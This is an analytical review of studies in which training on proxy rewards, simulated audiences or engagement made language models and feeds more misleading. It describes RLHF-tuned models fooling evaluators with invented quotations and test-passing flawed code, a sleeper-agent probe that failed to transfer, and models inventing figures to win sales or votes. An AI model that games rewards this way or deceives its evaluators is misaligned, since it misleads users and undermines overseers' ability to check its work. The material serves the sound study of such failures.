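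Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so an unsure evaluator counted as not approving.

The central measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people approve. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both models got wrong. Suppose the base model makes 100 errors, and people approve 20% of the 60 that are easy to spot and 60% of the 40 that are subtle. Its false positive rate is 36%. Now suppose tuning corrects all the easy errors and leaves the subtle ones unchanged. The tuned model's overall rate would be 60%, although it is no better at fooling people. On the 40 questions that both models get wrong, the rate stays at 60%, as it should.

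Each reading question has only two options, so two models that both get it wrong have chosen the same answer. Any difference in approval must then come from the arguments, chance, or differences between evaluators. Programs are harder to match because they can be wrong to different degrees. In two of the paper's examples, the tuned model's program passed 26.8% of the tests, while the base model's passed none in one and 58.3% in the other. If tuned programs were more often nearly right, people might have approved more of them for that reason.

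*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) approaches the same problem differently. Its researchers collected up to one correct and one incorrect solution to each mathematics problem from each model, and gave judges 45 seconds per solution. They excluded problems with only correct or only incorrect solutions. They also sampled one of their models at several points in training, which can reveal a steady trend that a single before-and-after comparison can't show.

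### What changed after tuning

All three tuned models won more approval, and none became much more correct:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluator error, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
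| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than if they had tossed a coin.

Each of these false positive rates is based on roughly 100 wrong outputs, though the study used 250 questions. Wen and colleagues drew 200 of the questions, in balanced numbers, from those that both models got right and those that both got wrong. By the usual formula, the margin of error on each increase is about 13 points. The increases of 18 to 24 points are therefore unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but their exact sizes are uncertain. The same base model also has a false positive rate of 41.0% in one reading comparison and 46.7% in the other, presumably because the two comparisons used different questions and judgments.

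The table also shows which kind of mistake became more common. Evaluators can approve a wrong output or fail to approve a correct one. The error rate is the sum of the two, while the approval rate is the rate of correct outputs, plus the wrong ones approved, minus the correct ones not approved. Solving for the changes gives

Δ(wrong and approved) = [Δ(error) + Δ(approval) − Δ(correctness)] / 2

Δ(correct and not approved) = [Δ(error) − Δ(approval) + Δ(correctness)] / 2

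If correctness did not change, the extra errors in programming are almost all wrong programs that people approved (14.4 of 14.4 points). With the general reward model, approved wrong answers rose by 8.4 points and unapproved correct ones fell by 1. But with the task-specific reward model, errors rose by 15.6 points, of which 10.8 came from people approving wrong answers and 4.8 from people failing to approve correct ones. So tuning with that reward seems to have made wrong answers more convincing and correct answers somewhat less so, which is odder than a general gain in persuasiveness.

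Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people. In a test across evaluators, the p-values were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The programming result, which came from only ten evaluators, was just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Evaluators also tried at least as hard with the tuned model. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

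Evaluators' comments suggest how the tuned models misled them. Both reading models invented evidence, but the base model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On a question about open-access publishing, the tuned model made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator accepted its answer because of them. The tuned model also more often argued for the same wrong answer throughout, while the base model sometimes switched from one option to the other, which alerted evaluators to the error.

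In programming, the base model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the tuned model's could pass all of the evaluator's tests. The tuned model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests, and the reward had trained the model to write programs that passed such tests.

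### Training on correctness instead

Wen and colleagues also tuned the models on true correctness. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the correct answer, and the programming model only for passing all the tests. Both sets of tuned models started from the same base models, so comparing them amounts to comparing the two rewards.

People judged these models on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness increased, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than under the proxy rewards. Wen and colleagues infer that flaws in the proxy rewards led the models to exploit human weaknesses.

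In the reading task, the two rewards differ in what they score as well as in accuracy. The proxy reward models scored the answer together with its argument, whereas the correctness reward ignored the argument. Training on correctness therefore gave the model no incentive to argue well, for right answers or wrong ones. This model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure", which counted as not approving. The lower false positive rate could come from not rewarding the arguments, in which case it would be little evidence of what an accurate reward for arguments would do.

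The programming comparison is cleaner because both rewards depend only on passing tests and differ in whether the program must pass the two easiest tests or all of them. Evaluators became more confident and better calibrated with the model trained on all the tests. This is some of the study's best evidence that the reward matters, although it comes from a small sample and one tuned model per reward.

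### A detector that did not transfer

Wen and colleagues also asked whether a method for detecting deliberately planted misbehaviour would catch the unplanned kind. They used a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had developed it to detect "sleeper agents", models that others had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in the prompt.

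The original probe needs only two short training examples, in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers yes in one and no in the other. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two gives a direction, and the probe scores each new output by how far the model's activity lies along it. On the sleeper agent, the probe ranked a random bad output above a random good one 99.3% of the time (a measure called AUROC). Wen and colleagues replaced the fixed direction with a small neural network and searched over training settings and layers. Even the best version did little better than chance (50%) on their own tuned model.

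They conclude that a detector's success on planted misbehaviour is poor evidence that it will work on behaviour that emerges in training. The result fits that conclusion, but it may have a simpler explanation. A sleeper agent writes flawed code in response to a trigger, so its internal activity may differ whenever the trigger is present. A model that makes an ordinary mistake may have no internal activity that marks the output as wrong. The probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the tuned model concealed something it knew.

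### Faults in the training pipeline

Chandna and colleagues set out to extend the study. They reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, using the original code, and again the proxy reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But in several runs, the tuned model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The fine-tuned base model that Wen and colleagues had published already answered B 88.5% of the time.

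A model that always answers B is right about half the time, whatever it has learned about the passages. If the original tuned model behaved this way, its accuracy was almost certain to stay flat.

A possible reason is that the training code cut the stories to fit a prompt of 482 tokens, although Llama 2 can handle 4,096 and the passages average about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough to settle the question unambiguously. GPT-4o answered no for about 86–88% of questions. It answered 92–95% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so it was a reasonable judge, though a strict one, because a shortened story can make one answer more likely without settling the question.

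The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but no part of the story, so they couldn't check an answer or a quotation against the text and could only score how plausible the argument sounded.

The covariance rule from the analysis of sycophancy predicts that training with a reward model that isn't given the story will leave accuracy flat and make arguments more plausible. Such a model will score the correct option higher on some questions and the wrong one higher on others, especially since Wen and colleagues had kept the most tempting wrong answer, so its covariance with correctness averages out near zero. Its covariance with plausible argument is positive on nearly every question. The missing story would therefore explain both results in the original study, without any general tendency of RLHF to mislead.

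Chandna and colleagues say that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentioned these limits. A table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs without a story. But the table also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it, so readers could hardly have learned from the table what the reward model was given.

The programming experiment had milder versions of the problem. The code cut off about 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest the output limit may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why people found the programs hard to read. They did not retrain the programming model, and they doubted that the limits could account for most of the programming effect.

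### The repaired experiment

To test the effect of these faults, Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model and gave both models the full story. The longer stories did not fit in Llama 2's context window, so they switched to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during tuning, compared with a change from about 52% to about 50% in the original study. The proxy reward also rose.

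Chandna and colleagues then put the faults back, using the shortened stories and a reward model that was not given the text, while keeping the new model and prompts. Accuracy barely rose above chance, so access to the story matters for learning to answer correctly. But the reward hacking, which they define as a rise in the proxy reward together with a fall in accuracy, did not return.

This result weakens both sides' claims. It suggests that the original effect was fragile, since it disappeared with a newer model and different prompts. It also means that the two faults alone cannot explain the effect, because they were present here and the effect was absent. This contradicts the summary by Chandna and colleagues, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to those faults. The effect may have disappeared because of the switch to Llama 3.1, the new prompts, or an interaction between one of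 these and the missing text.

The new prompts also described an external checker that marks each quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word, and they told the reward model not to trust unverified ones. Invented quotations were one of the main ways the original model fooled people. A reward model that can recognize them should be less likely to reward them, even when it can't see the story.

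The result also depends on how reward hacking is defined. Wen and colleagues predicted only that approval would rise out of proportion to correctness, which can happen without a fall in accuracy. A model whose accuracy stays near chance while its arguments grow more persuasive would fit that prediction but would not count as reward hacking under the stricter definition. Chandna and colleagues did not show the arguments to people, so they could not tell whether this happened.

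The same gap limits the successful run. A model that answers 72% of questions correctly still gets 28% wrong, and its wrong answers could be more convincing than before. Suppose people approved 70% of them, the rate for the original tuned model under this reward. Approved errors would make up about 20% of all answers, compared with about 35% for a model that is right half the time. Users would be better off overall, but the remaining errors would be just as hard to catch.

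Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings. Each run took about three days on eight A100 graphics processors, and they could do only one at a time, which is partly why they did not separate the effect of the new model from that of the new prompts. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they object that the study shows little about how far standard training on paid annotators' ratings has that effect.

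### The original authors' reply

The original authors answered that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because they wanted to simulate flawed supervision and see whether the resulting model would mislead people. They had not prompted the model to deceive anyone, fine-tuned it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that the reward models' flaws differed enough from those of real evaluators that the deception of humans still counted as unintended, though they accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

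They defended the details as realistic. Shortened inputs are common in popular training software, they said, and many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They had withheld the story from the reward model because real raters do not have time to check a long article against every answer. They cited earlier experiments in which human judges also had to assess arguments about QuALITY stories that they could not read.

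The reply is partly convincing. The model became better at fooling people who had the passage in front of them, even though nobody rewarded it for that. The human results are real measurements of those two models, and the re-examination does not overturn them.

But the defence does not fit how Wen and colleagues originally described their work. They contrasted it with studies that use reward functions designed to be exploited, and said that theirs followed standard, innocuous practice. A reward model without access to the story is also a poor simulation of their own evaluators, who could consult the story for three minutes. In the earlier experiments, judges who lacked the story had aids such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations. Shortening the story for the language model only prevents it from determining the answer, and does not simulate any weakness in human raters.

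### What a before-and-after difference measures

Wen and colleagues compared each tuned model with its own base, so their result measures the effect of everything in the tuning step, including its faults. The rise in false positives is the effect of PPO with a particular reward model, length limit and prompt.

The same reservation applies to similar results in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), where more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, an increase of 48% over the base. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. This supports the idea that responses can be rated more satisfying while being less honest, whether or not the reward was the cause.

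Comparing two rewards protects better against faults in the setup, since a fault that affects both tuned models equally cannot by itself create a difference between them. If the programming model trained on two tests and the one trained on all tests had the same length limits, those limits alone do not explain why one misled people more, though they could still have made the gap larger or smaller. The protection is weaker in the reading task because the missing story seriously impaired only one of the rewards. The proxy reward model had to judge answers without the text, while the correctness reward came from an answer key and did not need it.

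To isolate the cause in the reading task, researchers could keep the same model and prompts and vary only whether the full story goes to the language model, the reward model, both, or neither. Three training seeds for each of these four conditions would require twelve runs, or about 36 days on the hardware that Chandna and colleagues used. People would then have to judge the wrong answers, because accuracy and the proxy reward, even together, do not measure whether an argument fools anyone.

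## Models trained to win sales, votes and engagement

The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues were trying to find out whether an output was correct. Shoppers and voters have less time to check, and a seller earns as much from a false claim as from a true one if both sell the product. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win customers, votes and likes, and measured several kinds of harmful output before and after training. They report that as the models became more competitive, they also produced more deception, invented figures and populist rhetoric. As in the study by Wen and colleagues, the main comparison is between a tuned model and its own base.

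### A simulated market

El and Zou built the markets from real Amazon descriptions of electronics, biographies of US congressional candidates, and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each market had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each item, the model wrote a sales pitch, a short campaign speech or a social media post. Its instructions were to write a message that would win people over while staying faithful to the source. The base models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both already trained as assistants.

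The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters with short biographies. They included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two messages about the same item, wrote down some thoughts and chose one message.

El and Zou trained models on these choices in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the model writes two messages about an item and then learns to imitate the one that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback (TFB) adds a second task, predicting what all 20 characters wrote about the pair. After training, the tuned and base models competed on the test items before the same kind of audience. A tuned model that had learned nothing useful would win 50% of these contests.

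### What the detectors count

To measure harmful attributes, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about each message. The questions are narrower than their labels. "Disinformation" means any number or quantitative claim that does not appear in the prompt. This definition covers a post that reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said "at least 78". It would also include a harmless figure of speech that contains a number, but not a false claim without one. "Populism" means charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", so a speech that faithfully represents a candidate who talks that way would count. "Unsafe encouragement" means glamorizing dangerous or illegal acts.

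The misrepresentation question fits its label worst. It covers whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimizes conduct that would probably count as unfair competition or a deceptive practice, in wording that follows US consumer law. It does not cover whether the pitch matches the product description. In El and Zou's example, a tuned model's pitch described a watch case as silicone although the product description named no material. Read literally, the question would not cover that claim. The measured misrepresentation rates, between 1% and 4%, may therefore be a poor guide to how many pitches contained false claims.

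El and Zou checked each detector against their own labels on 20 messages. Their labels matched the detector's on 18 messages for four of the detectors and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. That is good agreement, but half of the messages were positive cases, which are rare in the actual outputs. If the misrepresentation detector wrongly flagged one clean pitch in a hundred, those errors alone would produce a misrepresentation rate of 1%, about the same as the base Qwen model's. Such errors mostly cancel in the comparison if they are equally common before and after training, but 20 messages are too few to tell whether they are.

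### The results as absolute rates

El and Zou mostly report relative increases. The absolute rates look less dramatic:

| Market and model | Wins against base, RFT / TFB | Attribute | Base | RFT | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% / 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% / 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% / 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
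| | | Populism | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% / 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| | | Populism | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% / 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% / 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

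The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media reported in the abstract is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. The abstract pairs that rise with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the two numbers come from different models. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales was trained with RFT, and its misrepresentation rate rose by only 5.7%. The abstract also combines results from different models in its election figures. The 4.9-point gain in votes comes from Llama trained with TFB, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen trained with RFT, which gained 2.4 points in votes.

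Eighteen of the 20 changes in the table are increases. Both exceptions are from Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell while its posts won more likes. But most of the changes are small for samples of this size. By the usual formula for comparing two frequencies, the margin of error is about 0.9 points for Qwen's misrepresentation and 3.9 points for its populism. Only three changes exceed their margin of error: Qwen's two increases in social media disinformation and Llama's decrease under TFB. Matching the messages item by item might detect more.

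El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with a second audience, described by age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism again rose for both models under both methods. This consistency is stronger evidence than any single change, at least for populism, where the increases amount to more than a few messages. But seven of the 12 changes in the other three measures were decreases. El and Zou acknowledge this and describe disinformation and unsafe encouragement as sensitive to how the audience is specified.

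The second experiment also gives an idea of how much the rates vary without training. The base models write without any exposure to an audience, so their rates should be the same in both experiments except for chance or a different draw of articles. The base Llama's disinformation rate on social media was 7.78% in one experiment and 5.86% in the other, and the base Qwen's was 1.66% and 2.70%. Llama's apparent improvement after training, 2.3 points, is only slightly larger than the 1.92-point difference between its two base rates.

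### An audience that cannot check

A simulated audience might reward tricks that would not work on people. El and Zou note that GPT-4o-mini may favor messages in its own style. They therefore showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the base Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. People chose the tuned model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same as the simulated rate of 55.9%. The reported p-value of 0.00016 overstates the evidence because it treats the 925 choices as independent, although they concern only 49 products. Still, the gain in sales appeal seems to carry over to people for this model and this market. El and Zou did not run the same check for votes or likes, and simulated likes are very different from engagement on a live platform.

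The simulated characters chose between two messages without seeing the source, so they could not penalize an invented detail. The reward model that judged arguments about a story it had not read had the same limitation. Real customers may know something about the product, and El and Zou suggest that training on their choices might produce less fabrication.

### The missing control

Even if the attributes did increase, the audience's preferences may not have caused the increase. Tuning also trained the models on their own earlier outputs and changed weights that the developers had carefully set. Any fine-tuning might make a model less faithful to its source.

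Some of the results suggest that harm is not simply a result of winning more, since it did not always grow with the gain. The largest relative rise in misrepresentation, 57%, came from the Qwen model that won 50.1% of its contests, which is effectively no gain. With the second audience, Qwen under TFB won 57.8%, but its misrepresentation rate rose only from 1.17% to 1.24%.

Selection also has trouble explaining why Qwen's social media disinformation rose so much. By the covariance rule, the audience's choices can make invented numbers more common only if posts containing them tend to win. The base model invents a number in 1.66% of posts, so at least one post in a random pair does so 1 − 0.9834² = 3.3% of the time. Even if such posts won every contest against clean posts, only 3.3% of the winners would contain an invented number. If they won 60% of those contests, the share would be 2.0%.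 The model trained to imitate the winners invented a number in 3.97% of its posts. The excess over 3.3% could be due to chance or to the model exaggerating a pattern in its training data, but fine-tuning itself may also have contributed. Selection alone could explain Qwen's rise in populism, because populist speeches would only have to win about 58% of their contests with other speeches. El and Zou could check both cases by counting how often flagged messages won.

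A control arm would directly test whether the audience's choices caused the changes. Researchers could train another copy of each model on one message from each pair, picked by coin toss, with the same items and number of steps. The two tuned models would then differ only in how their examples were chosen. If the coin-toss model also invented numbers in 4% of its posts, the audience's choices would not explain the rise. If the rate stayed near 1.7%, those choices would be the likely cause. A third copy could learn from the losing messages, which should push an attribute in the opposite direction if the audience rewards it. For text feedback, the control would also have to predict the 20 comments on each pair, since learning from that much of GPT-4o-mini's writing could change a model's style by itself.

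*The Moltbook Files* (2026) shows how much such an arm can change a conclusion. Its researchers fine-tuned language models on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and the models became less truthful on the TruthfulQA benchmark. Truthfulness fell to a similar extent when they fine-tuned on the same amount of Reddit text instead. They concluded that the loss was a general effect of fine-tuning on social media text, whereas the first result alone would have suggested that Moltbook posts were the cause.

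The control would have taken little computing time. Each of El and Zou's training runs took one or two hours on a single graphics processor, and the control would use a coin toss in place of an audience. Training two models in three markets, with five seeds each, would take 30 to 60 processor-hours, compared with about 75 for the whole original study. The extra seeds would also show how much results vary between training runs. El and Zou's reported standard deviations do not include this variation because they come from running the detector three times.

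### Persuading real people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) avoid several of these problems in their preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, they randomly assigned 76,977 British adults to different models and instructions. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model that argued for one side, and rated it again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

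In the second experiment, the team compared four versions of two Llama 3.1 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion:

- The base version had gone through fine-tuning on 100,000 ordinary conversations, with no attempt to make it persuasive.
- The imitation version learned from about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues in the first experiment.
- The reward-model version wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. A reward model, which the team had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, then picked the reply that it predicted would change the person's mind most.
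- The last version used the reward model to choose among the imitation model's replies.

The reward-model arm uses best-of-N selection, so fine-tuning cannot explain its difference from the base version. The base version has already had a neutral kind of fine-tuning, so the imitation comparison is closer to the control that El and Zou lacked.

To measure accuracy, the team had GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims from about 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the team counted scores above 50 as accurate. By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 messages, and their ratings correlated with the automatic ones at 0.84. Those messages all came from GPT-4o, so the check does not show that the scores are as reliable for the Llama models.

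Selection for persuasion made the Llama models more persuasive and somewhat less accurate:

| Comparison | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model selection, Llama models | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitating persuasive dialogues, Llama models | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

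With the reward model, the small Llama moved people by about 9 points instead of 6, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less from selecting among candidate replies, 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidates were more alike.

The large loss of accuracy in the last row is the least informative about objectives. The two versions of GPT-4o differ in their post-training, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained for, and persuasion may have had no part in it. The 2.2-point loss from reward-model selection is the one attributable to a known objective.

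### The reward or the number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive models are less accurate because they make more claims. Their best evidence comes from randomly giving each model one of eight persuasion strategies, the most successful of which was to provide facts and evidence. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to do this, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and the share of those claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The model was the same in both cases, so accuracy can fall without any new training for persuasion.

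False claims do not seem to persuade better than true ones. When the team told the large Llama to use fabricated information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points and persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance. This is a weak test because the instruction produced so few extra falsehoods. But across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the team controlled for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy therefore looks more like a side effect of making many claims than a technique that the reward reinforces.

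For the reward-model arm, however, the number of claims explains only part of the result. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation. In the comparison of strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, so the extra claims should have added about 0.35 points, but the observed gain was 2.32. The gap is smaller for accuracy. The facts-and-evidence instruction lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about one point per extra claim, and at that rate 1.15 claims would account for about 1.2 points of the observed 2.2-point drop. These are crude extrapolations from one set of models to another, but they suggest that the reward model also selected for something besides the number of claims. Fact-checking the discarded replies as well could help identify it, by showing whether the reward model scored the less accurate of two replies higher when both made the same number of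 claims.

The Llama models in the imitation arm, by contrast, became more accurate after training on persuasive dialogues, so such training is evidently not enough to make a model less truthful. GPT-4o probably wrote many of those dialogues, and the Llama models may have picked up its accuracy along with its arguments.

The drop in the share of accurate claims also understates the increase in inaccurate claims a listener hears, because the models make more claims overall. In the 500 conversations that the team's analysis identified as likely to be the most persuasive, the models made an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, or roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation. Across all conditions, they averaged 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, or roughly 0.9 per conversation.

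### Evidence from 2026

No direct replication of either study seems to have appeared by October 2026, though newer work bears on both. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents ran competing businesses and emailed each other in a setup that was not designed to provoke bad behaviour. A classifier labelled 12.6% of their 2,583 emails misaligned, mostly for false factual claims, and such emails were more likely when an agent's stock was low. An agent's situation can therefore prompt false claims without any training on sales. A test of sales training would have to put the base and tuned models under the same commercial pressure.

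The number of claims also mattered in a follow-up to the persuasion experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) limited an AI to messages of human length at human speed. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of trained debaters. The limits changed other things besides the number of claims, but across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, that number accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The study compares AI with people and does not vary the training objective, so it doesn't show how much a reward for persuasion reduces accuracy.

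It does suggest why such a reward would do little to protect accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A reward model trained on these listeners' reactions would have had almost no signal for penalizing false claims.

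## Twitter's feed with and without engagement ranking

El and Zou trained language models to write posts that would win likes. The ranking algorithm behind a social media feed instead selects from posts that people have already written, usually to maximize engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent reading. This selection can also have an objective-induced bias. If angry posts attract more replies, a feed that maximizes replies will contain a larger share of angry posts than the pool it draws on, and readers who see only the selected posts may not notice.

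Comparing feeds is therefore much like comparing answers with and without best-of-N selection, except that people write the candidates. The same covariance rule applies, so an attribute is more common in the feed than in the pool of available posts if the algorithm tends to show posts that have it.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of bias on Twitter, using data collected in February 2023. Engagement ranking showed people angrier and more partisan tweets than a newest-first feed would have, and people liked the political tweets it selected less than those in the newest-first feed. A 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues reported the same results, and its supplement gives the averages behind each effect.

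### Two feeds for the same person

The participants were 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. Each installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and covered the page while it did so. At the same moment, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. The person then rated both sets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said whether it was political, what its author seemed to feel, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. People could take part up to four times, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

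Milli and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, 26 outcomes and analysis method, so they could not pick the outcomes that happened to look striking. They departed from the plan in small ways, such as allowing repeat participation because they could not recruit enough users and stopping short of 2,000 pairs when the budget ran out.

For each outcome, they averaged a person's ratings within each feed, took the difference between the two feeds, and averaged the differences over all participants. They then ran a paired permutation test. If the ranking had no effect, it would not matter which of a person's two feeds was labelled "engagement", so the test randomly swaps the labels for each person, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

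Pairing makes the comparison more sensitive because stable differences between people cancel out. With 806 people in each of two separate groups, a difference smaller than about 0.1 standard deviations could easily be due to chance. The paired test detected a difference of 0.065 standard deviations. All the effects that were significant at the 5% level remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 1%.

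Researchers can also collect paired feeds without volunteers. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used automated accounts that logged in twice a day in November 2022 and saved the first 50 tweets of each feed. But an automated account has no human user to survey about which tweets they want to see.

### What engagement ranking changed

The table gives the main results, with effects in standard deviations (SD) relative to the newest-first feed. The last column is for a feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated preferences.

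| Outcome (scale) | Newest-first average | Engagement average | Engagement effect | Stated-preference effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 | +0.11 |
| Partisanship (0 to 2) | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| Hostility to the other side (share of tweets) | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 | +0.44 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
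| Reader wants such tweets, all (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 | +1.1 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 | +0.8 |

Partisanship measures how far a tweet leans, whether left or right. Hostility measures whether a left-leaning tweet attacks people on the right, or the reverse. Non-political tweets count as zero on both.

The standard deviation here measures how much people's newest-first feeds differ from each other. For hostility, it is about 13 percentage points. Engagement ranking adds 3.1 points, or 0.24 standard deviations. That is about one more hostile tweet in every three feeds of ten tweets, an increase of more than a third over the newest-first rate. The standard deviation also depends on how many tweets each person rated. With only ten per feed, some of the difference between people comes from which tweets happened to be newest. If each person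 rated more tweets, the standard deviation would shrink, and the same 3.1 points would be a larger effect in standard deviations.

Anger increased most. Among political tweets, the share that expressed any anger rose from 52% to 62%. Readers felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, since platforms want people to come back. The increases in anger, partisanship and hostility were similar when GPT-4, rather than readers, labelled the tweets.

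The averages mostly describe left-leaning users, who made up 77% of the sample. Engagement ranking raised the share of political tweets that were hostile from 34% to 43% in their feeds, and from 45% to 48% in right-leaning users' feeds. Right-leaning tweets made up 8% of the political tweets in left-leaning users' newest-first feeds and 16% in their engagement feeds. For right-leaning users, left-leaning tweets made up 21% of the political tweets in both feeds.

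Engagement is a proxy for what users want, and here it was a poor one. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own randomized tests, in which the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform. But the people surveyed wanted its tweets only slightly more than those in the newest-first feed, and they wanted its political tweets less, rejecting 22% of them compared with 16% in the newest-first feed. Survey answers are also a proxy, because people may claim more high-minded tastes than they have.

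### Ranking by what users say they want

To build the stated-preference feed, Milli and colleagues pooled each person's two feeds and kept the ten tweets the person rated highest, breaking ties at random. Because they used the same ratings to measure how much people wanted the tweets, large gains on that measure were guaranteed, and the other attributes are more informative.

The stated-preference feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and it made readers happier. It had slightly more of all three than the newest-first feed, but about half its candidate tweets came from the engagement feed. Ten tweets picked at random from the same candidates would have scored about 0.12 SD above the newest-first feed on both partisanship and hostility, roughly halfway between the two original feeds. The stated-preference feed scored only 0.04 SD above it on partisanship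 and 0.05 SD on hostility, so people's ratings did select against both.

The feed without engagement ranking was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Tweets attacking the reader's own side became rarer, while tweets attacking the other side remained about as common as in the engagement feed. A platform that adopted this ranking could therefore show people fewer opposing views without reducing the hostility they see toward their opponents. Milli and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side afterwards.

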